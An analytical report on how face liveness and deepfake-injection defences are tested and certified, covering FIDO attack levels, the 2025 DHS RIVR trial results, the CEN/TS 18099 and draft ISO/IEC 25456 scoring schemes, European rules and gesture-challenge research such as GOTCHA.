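It is unclear whether FIDO has required more since. Chris Allgrove, chief technology officer of the testing laboratory Ingenium, said in a talk covered by Biometric Update's *Fraud, evolved* that FIDO had added injection requirements to its authenticator programme. A few months later, Biometric Update and Goode Intelligence's *2026 Injection Attack Detection Market Report & Buyer's Guide* (2026) also listed injection protection among the criteria of both programmes. Version 4.1 restricts its injection rule to face verification, so the two accounts either describe a later change or are mistaken. The guide adds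 that FIDO's standard doesn't specifically assess how well the defences perform. Allgrove argued that injection testing has to go beyond a "desk-based review", a phrase that fairly describes the present rule. Vendors who want their injection defences attacked have to use another scheme, such as the European standard CEN/TS 18099.

### What a level measures when software gets cheap

FIDO uses ISO's definition of attack potential, a measure of an attacker's capability given their "knowledge, proficiency, resources and motivation". In practice it assigns the levels to fakes, and all four of its factors measure what is needed to make one. This makes little difference with a silicone mask, because every new victim requires another mask and more skilled work. But experts may spend months developing a face-swap program that a layman can use the same afternoon it is released. BEAT's separate scores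 for devising an attack and carrying it out would have shown this difference, whereas FIDO uses a single level for both the expert and the layman.

The rulebook has not fully kept up with the technology. Its list of species places video animated from a single photo in Level A if the tool is cheap, but its description of Level C still gives an animated photo as an example of sophisticated computer vision. Schuckers's slides from June 2026 still listed "deepfake display" under Level C, in a table credited to version 4.1, and included a demonstration of a real-time deepfake of a keynote speaker at a 2025 conference. The levels for synthetic voices are also unclear. Cheap synthesisers that learn from short recordings are Level B, while those built from the speech of a large population and then tuned to one person are Level C. Current voice-cloning models fit both descriptions, because developers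 train them on many speakers and the user then supplies only a few seconds of the target's voice.

FIDO expects this drift and says it will revise the levels as knowledge of how to mount attacks spreads, but existing certificates don't change when the levels do. The FIDO Alliance (2024) certified iProov's product in July 2024, after a laboratory evaluation that June, and the certificate runs until January 2028. The product scored 0.00% against the Level A and B fakes of mid-2024. Someone with only a laptop may now be able to make a deepfake that required an expert then, and the laboratory may never have tried that fake because it didn't have to test Level C. Allgrove similarly said that the assurance from injection testing fades and that laboratories need to repeat the tests regularly.

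The cost of materials is an even poorer guide for injection attacks. Allgrove thinks they are probably slightly harder to set up than presentation attacks, but an attacker who has managed it can repeat the attack at scale, and online communities (one with 45,000 users) share instructions.

Some of what the levels measure still depends on the attacker's circumstances. FIDO places fakes that need video of the victim in Level B because video is harder to get than a photo. That is reasonable for most private individuals but less so for an executive whose talks are on YouTube, so the same program might be a Level A threat to the executive and a Level B threat to a private individual. The levels also don't measure the ability to keep up a conversation, which matters far more on a video call than for unlocking a phone.

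A level is best read as a measure of how hard an attack is to carry out on a particular date. For someone assessing a new generator, a drop in that difficulty may be the most important result. If the generator lets a layman with one photo make a fake that used to take an expert more than a week, and detectors accept the new fake as often as the old one, the IAPAR won't change. But the attack will have moved from Level C to Level A, and many more people will be able to carry it out.

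## The US government's 2025 liveness trials

iBeta and FIDO test products one at a time and publish few of the error rates they measure. In 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) put 18 face liveness systems through one trial, and the results, published in March 2026, give figures for every system. The trial was part of the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), which also tested how well software spots forged identity documents and matches selfies to genuine ones.

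The Maryland Test Facility, which ran the rally for DHS, lists each system under an alias such as P9 or A2. Vendors choose whether to reveal theirs. At least five have, and they account for seven of the 18 entries. The 11 anonymous entries probably did worse overall, since a vendor with a poor result has little reason to identify itself.

### Stored images and live volunteers

*Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of biometric test. A technology test runs software over a fixed collection of samples, which is cheap and easy to repeat but may miss problems that arise in real use. In a scenario test, volunteers use the product in a setting that imitates real use. An operational test studies a product where customers actually use it.

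NIST ran a large technology test in 2023 and published the results as IR 8491. The test covered 82 passive algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *ID R&D claims leadership among 'extremely accurate' leaders in NIST PAD test*. They were software only, so NIST could test them offline on existing images.

RIVR combined the two approaches. The 12 passive systems analysed samples the testers had already collected. For the six active systems, volunteers went through the whole process on a phone, and the testers also measured how long it took and how satisfied the volunteers were. Paravision (2026), one of the vendors, reports that 645 volunteers took part and the phones included an iPhone 14, a Samsung Galaxy S22 and a Google Pixel 7.

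The attacks came in three classes. Class A was printed photos and screen replays, Class B was masks and cut-out photos, and Class C was attacks that need specialised hardware or a larger budget. The classes resemble FIDO's levels, but RIVR tested every system against Class C.

DHS set a minimum threshold and a stricter goal for each measure in advance. The threshold for BPCER, the share of genuine users rejected, was 5%. The goals for active systems included a 20-second transaction time and a 95% satisfaction rate. According to Incode, another vendor, the published APCER is the rate for the worst subtype within the worst class, as under ISO's worst-species rule.

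### Three good results

Only one of the 12 passive systems met the APCER threshold, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. Eight met at least the BPCER threshold, so most were better at letting in genuine users than at keeping out fakes. Of the six active systems, two met the APCER threshold and another met the APCER goal, but only two met the BPCER threshold.

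The table shows the three strongest entries. The satisfaction rate and transaction time for Identy.io's system come from Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*.

| Entry | Vendor | APCER | BPCER | Time | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P9 (passive) | Paravision | 1.7% | Under 0.5% | 2.3 seconds | Not measured |
| A5 (active) | Idemia Public Security | 3.3% | 4.8% | 23 seconds | 93% |
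| A2 (active) | Identy.io | 0% | 6% | 18.1 seconds | 96.3% |

P9 and A5 were the only entries to meet every threshold. A2 met the goal on every measure except BPCER, where it missed even the threshold. Out of 10,000 genuine applicants, P9 would reject fewer than 50, A5 would reject 480 and A2 would reject 600. However, Identy's figure depends on the phone. *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), the company's press release, reports a BPCER of 3.4% on Android and one percentage point above the threshold on iPhones.

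Paravision advertises its system as about ten times faster than the best active one, but the comparison is unfair. Paravision's 2.3 seconds covers only the software's analysis of a sample, while Idemia's 23 seconds covers the whole transaction, including the time a volunteer needed to take the picture.

According to the press release, no attack got past Identy's system, but the number of attacks isn't given. The published error rates suggest there may have been 60. One acceptance in 60 attempts is 1.7%, which matches Paravision's rate exactly, and two are 3.3%, which matches Idemia's exactly. Eight are 13.3%, which is close to the rate for Incode's passive system. That system came second to Paravision's, with an APCER eight times as high, according to Paravision.

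This suggests 60 attacks per subtype, although multiples of 60 would fit too. If Identy's system also faced 60 attacks of each subtype, its true error rate for any one subtype could be as high as 4.9% at 95% confidence. One or two accepted fakes would then separate the three systems in the table, which is too few to rank them on security.

### Whether active systems are safer

Three of the six active systems, which ask users to do something such as turn their heads or follow a dot on the screen, met the APCER threshold, against one of the 12 passive systems. The result favors active systems, but with so few entries, luck could account for some of the gap. If the four successful entries had been scattered at random among the 18, at least three would have been active about 8% of the time.

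The label "active" is also misleading here. Identy, whose system had the best security in the active group, says its liveness detection is entirely passive and requires no gestures. The system was in that group because RIVR tested its whole capture process. Controlling the camera may help a system even without gestures, for instance by giving it more to analyse than a finished selfie. RIVR can't separate the effect of camera control from that of gestures, because the groups differed in both.

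Results from Aware, a vendor that entered both groups, show that neither approach is better against every kind of fake. Its active system stopped all Class A and B attacks, while its passive system stopped all Class C attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track*. The passive system did not meet the APCER threshold, so it must have accepted too many of the cheaper fakes.

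Aware's active system seems to have had the opposite problem. It met the BPCER threshold and did well on time and satisfaction, but Idemia's was the only active system to meet every threshold, so Aware's probably missed the APCER threshold because of Class C attacks. With Aware's passive system, a buyer would have been wrong to assume that a product able to stop sophisticated attacks would also stop simple ones.

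Active systems are often harder to use. This was clearest in RIVR's 2024 predecessor, the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration (RIVTD), which tested six active and 15 passive systems with about 660 volunteers and more than 1,200 attacks. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that the median active system accepted 85% of genuine users, while the median passive system made no errors with them. Active systems failed 9% of users aged 18 to 45 and 20% of those 46 or older. Two systems of each type stopped every attack.

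The passive systems had an advantage in 2024 because they worked from well-lit pictures taken under staff supervision, while the active systems had to handle whatever the volunteers did.

It is hard to tell whether active systems improved between the two trials. In 2024 none of them met the BPCER benchmark of 3%. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* reports that the best rate was 3.5%, which would have met the 5% benchmark DHS used in 2025. Idemia's system stopped every attack in 2024 but had an APCER of 3.3% a year later. Different attacks, a changed product or chance could each explain the increase.

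### Certified products in the same trial

Several RIVR vendors also have perfect scores from iBeta. Identy reports 0% for both APCER and BPCER at Levels 1 and 2, and Paravision reports the same at Level 2 in *Making Sense of DHS RIVR PAD in a World of iBeta*. Despite these matching scores, the two systems performed differently in RIVR. Paravision's accepted a few fakes, while Identy's accepted none but rejected more genuine users than DHS allows.

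Paravision argues that a test is more useful to buyers when it is hard enough to produce some errors, because buyers can't choose between products that all score zero. Paravision did well in RIVR and so benefits from this argument, but the argument is sound. The company also notes that iBeta often lets a product reject up to 15% of genuine users, three times the RIVR threshold.

Incode's results differ even more. Its passive system had an APCER of roughly 13% in RIVR, yet the company reports 0% for both error rates at iBeta's Level 3 in early 2026. Incode says it kept improving its models after the trial and got from one result to the other in two or three months. That may be true, but the two laboratories also used different fakes, so part of the change could come from the test. A buyer would need to see RIVR results for the new version to find out.

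### Dim light and no supervision

Howard and colleagues measured how much a passive system's performance depends on the conditions in which people take selfies. Howard and most of the others work at the laboratory of SAIC, a contractor that runs tests for DHS. In September 2024 they photographed 634 paid volunteers with the three phone models that Paravision lists for RIVR, then ran the pictures through nine commercial passive systems. The vendors had set their systems to reject about 1% of genuine users.

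In the baseline condition, a staff member guided each volunteer under bright office lighting of at least 600 lux and checked the picture. The low-light condition was the same, but with the lighting at 20 lux or less. In the automatic condition, volunteers followed instructions on the screen, and an app took the picture once the face was centred and large enough. A system met the benchmark if it rejected fewer than 3% of genuine users on the phone where it performed worst.

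| Condition | Systems meeting the benchmark | Mean BPCER | Median BPCER | Modelled BPCER of a typical system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office light, with staff | 7 of 9 | 4% | 0% | 1.4% |
| Automatic capture | 4 of 9 | 8% | 2% | 2.8% |
| Low light, with staff | 1 of 9 | 14% | 4% | 5.4% |

The last column comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between vendors and between phones. For a typical system, the probability *p* of rejecting a genuine user follows

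ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = −4.27 + *b*,

where *b* is 0 in office light, 0.70 with automatic capture and 1.40 in low light. Since the left side is the logarithm of the odds, automatic capture multiplies the odds of an error by *e*<sup>0.70</sup>, or about two, and low light multiplies them by *e*<sup>1.40</sup>, or about four.

Some systems were far more fragile than the typical one. One rejected nobody in office light, but in low light it rejected 66% of genuine users on the iPhone and only 4% on the Samsung. Another rejected 44% of genuine users on the Samsung in office light and 16% in low light, so low light doesn't always increase rejections. In the model, the phone accounts for almost as much of the variation as the vendor, and the study included only three of the thousands of types of phone that customers might use.

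The doubling under automatic capture is harder to interpret than the effect of low light, because the automatic condition also had warmer, more frontal light. The absence of staff may not explain the whole increase.

The study included no attacks, so it directly shows only that bad conditions inconvenience genuine users. Howard and colleagues argue that bad conditions also weaken security. Almost everyone who uses such a system is genuine, so an operator whose customers complain will be tempted to loosen the threshold. The looser threshold applies to everyone, including an attacker with a carefully lit fake.

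Errors also add up when a bank combines liveness detection with other checks. SAIC's *A 'Real' Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026) reports that DHS evaluated 3,024 combinations of liveness detector, face matcher and document checker. The median combination accepted only 46% of genuine users, and fewer than 1% of combinations met the targets for both security and ease of use. SAIC sells testing services, so it has a reason to stress bad results, but the 46% figure isn't surprising. If three checks each pass 77% of genuine users, and their errors are independent, only 46% will pass all three.

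### Deepfakes in the trial

The 2025 liveness trial appears not to have included injected deepfakes. Paravision and Incode mention attacks using prints, replayed videos, masks and specialised hardware, all of which an attacker would show to a camera. Identy treats injection as a separate threat and says it has other defences against it, so its 0% result applies only to fakes shown to a camera.

In a post about RIVR's second track, however, Incode says that the track tested deepfakes and injection attacks. This is probably a mistake, because Incode's own post about the liveness results and Biometric Update both describe the second track as document validation.

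In September 2026, DHS expanded RIVR to explicitly target deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents (Kimery, 2026, *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*). Newsroom America's summary of the DHS announcement lists "deepfake data sharing" as one of four parts of the 2026 programme, alongside attack detection, selfie matching and document validation.

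## CEN/TS 18099 and draft ISO/IEC 25456: testing fakes fed in behind the camera

Spoofing tests send every fake through a camera or microphone, so they don't show what happens when a deepfake reaches the software as data. The first standard for that case was CEN/TS 18099, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024). CEN, a European standards body, published it in November 2024 as a technical specification, a provisional kind of standard with an initial life of three years. An international version, ISO/IEC 25456, is in preparation. Its first working draft, ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), dates from April 2025 and sets out the whole test.

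The draft's numbers could still change. ISO/IEC's project page lists the standard as a working draft whose comment period has closed (comments were due in June 2025). A sponsored Biometric Update article, *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), gives 2027 as the planned publication date and quotes iBeta's David Yambay as saying that many points are "still in the discussion phase". But the draft follows the European specification closely and uses the same seven criteria for rating attacks. Persona (2026), an identity verification company, gives the same minimum requirements for the top level of the European test as the draft does for its own. The draft is therefore a fair guide to what laboratories already do.

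### Why a spoofing test can miss a deepfake

A product that rejects every deepfake played on a tablet may be detecting only the tablet. If so, it has nothing to detect when an attacker feeds in the same deepfake behind the camera, without a tablet.

Injection is hard to rule out because the camera usually belongs to the applicant. When someone opens a bank account from home, their own phone or laptop records their face, and software on a remote server evaluates the data it receives. Draft ISO/IEC 25456 acknowledges that the software can't confirm the data came from a real camera.

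Experts at the European Association for Biometrics (EAB) consider it technically possible for cameras to authenticate their recordings with cryptography, but they don't expect this to become mandatory soon, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*. Many webcams and built-in cameras have no such protection.

### The route and the fake

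The draft separates the injection attack method, which is the route the data takes in, from the injection attack instrument, which is the fake itself. In one class of method, the attacker substitutes something the software accepts as a genuine camera or microphone. In the other, a genuine device records as usual, and the attacker replaces its data on the way to the software.

The instruments fall into three categories:

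| Category | What the attacker injects | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | A genuine recording of the target | A stolen video, a replay of an earlier session |
| Modified | A recording altered to impersonate the target, in advance or live | A prepared deepfake, a live face swap, a converted voice |
| Artificial | A wholly generated sample | An AI-generated face |

The draft calls each pairing of a method with a species of fake an attack type.

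Defences divide the same way. Some protect the route, for example by detecting a virtual camera or encrypting the connection. Others examine the fake, by looking for blur around the mouth and eyes or by asking the user to do something. The draft recommends both, so that an attacker must find a working route and make a convincing fake.

A better face-swap program improves the fake but not the route used to inject it. A product that blocks every route the laboratory tries will stop the best deepfake as surely as the worst, so its success doesn't show whether it could detect either. Under the draft, a laboratory that can't inject anything in the time available doesn't have to make the fakes, so a product can pass without being tested against any deepfakes.

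Yambay told Biometric Update that iBeta doesn't mind which part of a system stops an attack, as long as something does. That makes sense for a bank, which only needs the attack to fail, but someone assessing a generator needs to know whether the fake would have worked if it had got through. The draft allows a laboratory to test this by switching off a critical defence, such as virtual-camera detection, and trying the fake against the rest. An attack that needed the defence switched off then counts as harder to carry out.

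### What the draft requires

| | Level 1 (Basic) | Level 2 (Substantial) | Level 3 (High) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species of fake | None | At least 10 | At least 15 |
| Injection methods | None | At least 2 | At least 3 |
| Effort | Self-assessment, or 2 to 3 person-days | 25 person-days | At least 30 person-days |
| Attack scores the product must withstand | 0 to 19 | 0 to 39 | All, unless "not practical" |

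Level 1 is mostly paperwork, since the developer can declare that the product meets a list of technical requirements. At the higher levels, the laboratory works from a "security target", a document that describes the product, the threats it should withstand and its defences. The developer may write this document, but the laboratory must check that it covers the existing threats. The laboratory must also use some fakes and methods that the security target doesn't list, which makes it harder for the developer to prepare for the exact test.

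The 25 days at Level 2 cover writing the security target, making the fakes, testing and reporting. Even if the laboratory spent all 25 days on the fakes, it would have only two and a half days for each of ten species. It will therefore depend heavily on tools and skills it already has, and two laboratories could find different weaknesses in the same product.

The draft doesn't make clear how many combinations of method and species a laboratory must test. Ten species and two methods make 20 possible attack types, and 15 species and three methods make 45, but elsewhere the draft requires only ten at both levels. A laboratory could meet that minimum at Level 2 by trying most of its fakes through only one method.

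The laboratory must also run at least 300 transactions with genuine users. The BPCER has to match the figure in the security target. The draft recommends a ceiling of 15%, or 45 rejections in 300, but doesn't require it.

For a full system, the draft replaces BPCER with the false non-match rate, which normally measures how often the matcher fails to recognise genuine users. But it gives the formula for BPCER, which measures how often the system mistakes genuine users for attackers. This looks like a copying error. Taken literally, the formula would leave out genuine users whom the system rejected because it couldn't match their faces.

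### Two successes instead of a percentage

The draft has no counterpart to APCER or IAPAR. A single successful attack counts as a discovered vulnerability. If the laboratory can reproduce the success at least once, the vulnerability counts as exploitable, and the product fails unless the attack scores above the level of the test. Carta, who edits both standards, calls this a deterministic approach meant to ensure that a system has no vulnerabilities, though he adds that no system is invulnerable.

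This can be much stricter than a percentage. Suppose a deepfake gets past a product 5% of the time. The product would usually meet FIDO's limit of 7% per species. Under the draft, it would fail as soon as the laboratory recorded two successes. If each of *n* attempts succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least two successes is

P = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> − *np*(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−1</sup>.

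With *p* = 0.05, this is about 26% for 20 attempts and 96% for 100. The verdict on a product could therefore depend on how many attempts the tester made. The draft sets no number of attempts for each fake and states only that it doesn't take very many to establish whether a species works reproducibly.

It makes sense not to count percentages here because a tester can inject an identical video file 150 times, whereas a mask held up 150 times is presented slightly differently each time. If the detector always treats that file the same way, the success rate is either 0% or 100%, and the last 149 attempts add no information. A rate would be more informative for live face swaps, because the performer moves differently on each attempt and the product may ask for different actions.

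But a pass or fail verdict leaves out how often a fake works, which a bank might want to know. A fake that works once in 50 attempts is a modest problem for a service that blocks people after five tries, while one that works every time is a serious problem. The draft lists "how consistently" a fake defeats the system among the questions an evaluation may answer, but provides no measure of it.

The loss is greater when comparing generators. If one program's fakes get through in two of 100 attempts and another's in 90, both have produced a reproducible attack. The draft would rate the two programs the same unless one is harder to use.

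### Scoring an attack

When an attack works, the laboratory scores how much effort it took. It uses a scheme from smartcard security and scores each of seven criteria twice, once for discovery and once for exploitation. Discovery covers devising the attack and showing that it works, possibly with help such as access to the source code. Exploitation covers repeating the attack under real conditions, using any scripts and tools produced during discovery. FIDO's levels merge these two phases.

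| Criterion | Steps, from easiest to hardest | Discovery | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Under an hour, 1 day, 3 days, 7 days, 25 days; over 25 days | 0, 1, 2, 3, 6, 10 | 0, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10 |
| Expertise | Layperson, proficient, expert, multiple experts | 0, 2, 5, 7 | 0, 2, 4, 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public, restricted, sensitive, critical | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 0, 2, 3, 5 |
| Equipment | Standard, specialised, bespoke, several bespoke items | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 0, 4, 6, 10 |
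| Access to the product | Easy, moderate, difficult | 0, 2, 4 | 0, 2, 4 |
| Access to the target's face or voice | Easy or not needed, moderate, difficult | 0, 4, 8 | 0, 4, 8 |
| Scrutiny | None, overseen by an operator | 0, 2 | 0, 3 |

The laboratory adds up the 14 scores. A total of 0 to 9 gets "no rating", 10 to 19 is Basic, 20 to 29 Enhanced Basic, 30 to 39 Moderate, and 40 or more High.

Suppose experts in two unrelated fields, such as animation and phone security, need just under 25 working days to devise an attack. One expert can then repeat it in just under seven days. Everything else is easy and scores zero. Later, someone packages the attack as a tool. A moderately skilled person can then get it working, and a layperson can repeat it, each in under a day.

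| | Original attack | Packaged tool |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery: time | 6 | 1 |
| Discovery: expertise | 7 | 2 |
| Exploitation: time | 6 | 3 |
| Exploitation: expertise | 4 | 0 |
| **Total** | **23** | **6** |

The attack drops from Enhanced Basic to "no rating", which is the worst result for a defender. It means the attack takes so little effort that a product open to it earns no assurance level.

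Both scores are below 40, so a product that let in either version of the attack would fail at Level 2 and Level 3. The two versions differ in how many people could carry them out.

The total can also be misleading. Suppose the tool's makers needed the full original effort, worth 13 points, but any layperson could then use the tool in under a day, worth 3. The total of 16 would make the attack Basic, although for everyone except the makers it is as easy as the one that scored 6. For a published generator, the exploitation score alone may be the better guide, since users don't have to repeat the discovery.

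Some of the criteria suit AI impersonation better than others. The draft adds no points for ordinary face images and voice recordings because it treats them as easy to obtain from the web, which is realistic for a bank's typical customer as well as for a chief executive. But scrutiny is the only criterion that reflects a live encounter, and a remote operator trained to spot fraud adds just five points. The scheme doesn't measure whether the impersonator can hold a conversation.

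The draft is also unclear about closer supervision. A laboratory can mark an attack "not practical", and so not count it, if a guard is physically present and the check is thorough. The draft's example of a thorough check is an operator in a remote session who asks the applicant to move a hand in front of the face. But an annex describes an attacker using a live face swap against that same request. Laboratories that followed the example literally could exclude an attack that the draft treats as realistic.

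### Attacks that work but don't count

A product fails only if a successful attack scores within the range for its level. The draft calls a successful attack above that range a residual risk. A product tested at Level 2 can therefore pass even if the laboratory attacks it successfully, provided the attack scores 40 or more.

For example, suppose an attack takes multiple experts more than 25 days to devise and needs one piece of bespoke equipment. Discovery scores 10 + 7 + 4 = 21. Repeating the attack takes multiple experts just under 25 days with the same equipment, which scores 8 + 6 + 6 = 20. The total is 41, so the product passes at Level 2.

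If someone released software that replaced the equipment and let a proficient user repeat the attack in under a day, the exploitation score would fall to 3 + 2 + 0 = 5. Even if the laboratory left the discovery score at 21, the total would be only 26, and the same product would fail. The draft notes that an attack's level can change over time, and Yambay expects scores to fall as technology advances. He sees this as an advantage because the scoring scheme can stay the same while the scores change. But a certificate already issued would still be based on the old score.

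Buyers may never hear of a residual risk, because the draft lets the developer keep the test report private, although the report is meant to be public. A certificate that gives only the level doesn't show whether the product withstood every attack the laboratory tried or the laboratory broke into it with great effort.

Yambay told Biometric Update that he believed the European test covers scores up to 39 at Level 2 and up to 49 at Level 3. The international draft has the same limit for Level 2, but it sets no upper limit for Level 3 except for attacks marked "not practical". The highest possible total is 89. If Yambay is right, a product could be certified at Level 3, the European test's highest level, despite a successful attack that scored 50.

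### Attacks on commercial services

*Seeing is Living?* (2022), by Li, Wang and colleagues, is the best-known independent study of deployed services. The team built a tool called LiveBugger to test commercial face liveness services with deepfakes. Most of the services had no defence aimed at deepfakes, and even those that had one could catch high-quality fakes but miss poor ones. The study came out two years before CEN/TS 18099, so it is better evidence of why a standard was needed than of how well services resist deepfakes now.

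Carta and colleagues also attacked working systems before the standard existed, in two studies that the draft cites. In 2022 they injected video into a remote identity service that combined a passport check with face recognition, and in 2023 they did the same to state-of-the-art liveness detectors. The studies show that injection can work, but they covered too few targets to show how common the weakness is.

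More recent results come mostly from vendors that passed. iProov's *Injection Attack Resilience in Liveness* reports that the company's product blocked every injection attempt over 40 days of independent testing, with a false rejection rate of 1.3%. The product holds the High level of CEN/TS 18099. If the 1.3% comes from four rejections in 300 genuine transactions, the true rate could be as high as 3% at 95% confidence.

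iProov described its product as the only one to hold both that certificate and the top level of a scheme run by Ingenium, the laboratory where Allgrove works. Companies that fail have no reason to publish, so iProov's result shows that High is achievable but not how the rest of the market would do.

Figures for real-world attacks are even less informative. Carta quotes an estimate from iProov that injection attacks rose by 783% in 2024, and one from Gartner, a research company, that they rose by 200% in 2023. Without the starting number of attacks, readers can't tell whether these increases amount to many more attacks or only a few, and neither figure shows how many succeeded.

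### American guidelines and European rules

In the United States, NIST now expects identity services to defend against injection, but its clearest numerical limit still concerns presentation attacks. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which federal agencies follow when checking identities online, requires an IAPAR below 7% for remote checks of faces or other biometrics. Laboratories must measure this rate according to ISO/IEC 30107-3, which does not cover injection. Independent organisations must also test the attack detection periodically.

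The changes NIST lists for this edition of its guidelines, SP 800-63-4, include new controls for injection attacks and forged media. Biometric Update's *iProov certified for biometric deepfake protection with Ingenium IAD test* places the injection requirement in section 3.14 of the volume on identity proofing. iProov says the guidelines refer to CEN/TS 18099. A reference would help spread the European test, but wouldn't by itself require every service to pass it.

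The Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services against the guidelines, has published certification criteria for the new edition, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

Carta credits the French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, with the first certification scheme for remote identity checks, in 2021, which already required penetration tests with injected fakes. The European telecommunications standards body, ETSI, then made the CEN test part of its own rules. Its specification TS 119 461 (ETSI, 2025) requires services to have an accredited laboratory test their injection defences before the end of 2026. Services need Level 2 for ETSI's baseline grade of identity check and Level 3 for its stricter "extended" grade.

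Services must repeat the test at least every two years. Face-swap software can change a lot in that time, so ETSI also requires them to keep their defences up to date between tests. For presentation attacks, ETSI requires each service to set an APCER goal in line with the best in the industry, but it doesn't specify a figure because a fixed number could soon be out of date.

European Union law brings in the CEN test indirectly. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/798* (2026) covers one way to sign up remotely for the European Digital Identity Wallet, an app for proving one's identity. It is for people who already have an electronic ID of "substantial" assurance and need an extra check to reach "high". The regulation doesn't name CEN/TS 18099, but it adopts ETSI's requirements at the extended grade, which call for Level 3.

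Biometric Update's *IAD testing set to take off as QTSP deadline passes* concludes too broadly that wallets will need High-level certification to sign people up. Under the regulation, countries should use electronic IDs that already have high assurance, and people who hold one don't have to prove their identity again.

France's ANSSI and Germany's BSI are among the agencies that will have to rely on these tests. In *Remote Identity Proofing for EUDI Wallet Onboarding*, published in July 2025, they say that CEN/TS 18099 needs more technical detail before anyone can use it to validate a product. They also say that test specifications are neither widely available nor consistent across Europe, and that auditors can interpret the requirements differently. Even so, they want injection testing to become mandatory as soon as possible. They note that applicants often have to film their identity document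 as well as their face, and that no standard covers tests with fake video of the document.

Work on the international standard may address some of these complaints. The EAB's experts are discussing a minimum list of injection methods that every laboratory would recognise, which would make results easier to compare. A separate ISO/IEC proposal, *Biometric deepfake attack detection*, would create a standard for testing and reporting how well biometric systems detect deepfakes, and it also explicitly aims to make results comparable. This proposal is closer to what an assessor of generators needs because it covers the fake itself rather than how it reaches the system.

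## Gesture and light challenges on video calls

A caller using a live face swap can turn their head on request, so researchers have looked for actions that a genuine caller can easily perform but that make the software fail visibly. Another approach is to flash light at the caller's face and check the reflection.

*DF-Captcha* (Mirsky, 2022) proposes an app that would challenge suspicious callers. The name comes from CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. The app would play a recorded message asking the caller to do something, such as fold an ear, stroke their hair or drop an object. It would then extract the few frames showing the response and check them with a detector trained on genuine people doing the same thing, so the detector wouldn't need examples of the attacker's software output.

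Mirsky expected deepfake software to fail because its developers can't train it on every possible action, and because it would have to simulate falling objects or spilled water while keeping the face realistic. Simulating these is a problem mainly for programs that animate a photo, since they generate the whole picture. A face swap replaces only the face in a real video of the performer, so it doesn't have to simulate the objects or the water.

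Mirsky also predicted that defenders would find new challenges faster than attackers could improve their software. The evidence was a small demonstration in which a program animating a single photo at 35 frames per second visibly failed a few challenges. Whether the prediction holds depends on how long a challenge stays difficult, and two experiments about four years apart give some idea of that.

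### Where a face swap breaks down

The earlier experiment is from New York University. *GOTCHA* (Mittal, Hegde and Memon, 2022; last revised May 2024) treats a face swap as a chain of components. Each component works well only on certain kinds of input, so the result is convincing only when the picture suits all of them.

| Component | What it does | What can upset it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and alignment | Finds the face and marks points on it, such as the corners of the mouth | Covered eyes, or a finger pressed into the cheek |
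| Segmentation (optional) | Separates the face from objects in front of it | Without this component, a hand or mask blends into the face |
| Face swapper | Draws the target's face with the performer's pose and expression | Angles and expressions missing from the training pictures |
| Blending and colour correction | Fits the new face onto the performer's head and matches the skin tone | A sudden change in the light |

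The face can also flicker when a hand moves quickly in front of it, because most programs draw each frame with little or no reference to earlier ones.

Mittal and colleagues filmed one person looking left, right, up and down, and trained a separate model on each direction. Each model drew the face well only at angles close to those in its own video, while a model trained on all four directions handled them all. An impersonator should therefore find it harder to fake a head turn when the target is a private person with a few frontal photos online than when the target is a celebrity whom people have filmed from every side.

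### Eight challenges on recorded faces

Mittal and colleagues filmed 47 people performing eight challenges and sitting normally, which gave 409 genuine videos. They then generated 55,838 fakes with three programs, using each participant in turn as the target and the others as impostors. LIA animates a photo, FSGAN swaps in a new face without training on the target, and DeepFaceLab trains a separate model for each target. The programs worked from recordings, so no impostor had to sustain a live call.

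In the human test, 43 people who had passed a screening on spotting deepfake flaws each rated 45 short clips. They noted whether the person in the clip had performed the challenge and marked on a slider how fake the video looked. A clip scored 100% if the challenge was missing, and otherwise its score depended on the slider. The AUC was 88.6%, and at a cut-off of 37% the judges classified 81.2% of clips correctly. This test left out LIA, which failed most of the challenges too obviously.

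The AUC doesn't show how much of this success was due to the challenges. With a challenge, scores rose by 25% for DeepFaceLab fakes, 12% for genuine videos and only 6% for FSGAN fakes. Mittal and colleagues explain that FSGAN's fakes already looked poor without a challenge. If these figures are percentage points, challenges made FSGAN's fakes slightly harder to tell from genuine videos.

The automatic test used the same logic. A fake scored 100% if software couldn't find the challenge in it, and otherwise its score depended on how much image quality it had lost. The test's AUC was 80.1%, while two published passive detectors reached 50.0% and 53.7% on the same kind of material, little better than chance.

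| Challenge | DeepFaceLab fakes that showed it | Average automatic score, all three programs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 13.0% |
| Turn the head | 97.6% | 26.5% |
| Light the face with a flash | 51.6% | 49.1% |
| Change expression | 30.1% | 61.3% |
| Put on sunglasses | 51.8% | 67.7% |
| Stick out the tongue | 20.3% | 82.0% |
| Put on a face mask | 22.0% | 82.6% |
| Press a finger into the face | 20.3% | 82.7% |
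| Cover the face with a hand | 11.2% | 91.4% |

Missing challenges added about three times as much to these scores as poor image quality did. Often the hand vanished behind the swapped face, which a person on the call would notice without software. Covering the face also ranked second, after turning the head, when 25 participants rated how willingly they would perform each challenge in an online meeting. The flash ranked last.

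The automatic score compares each fake with a genuine video of the target performing the same challenge, and a bank or colleague wouldn't normally have such a video.

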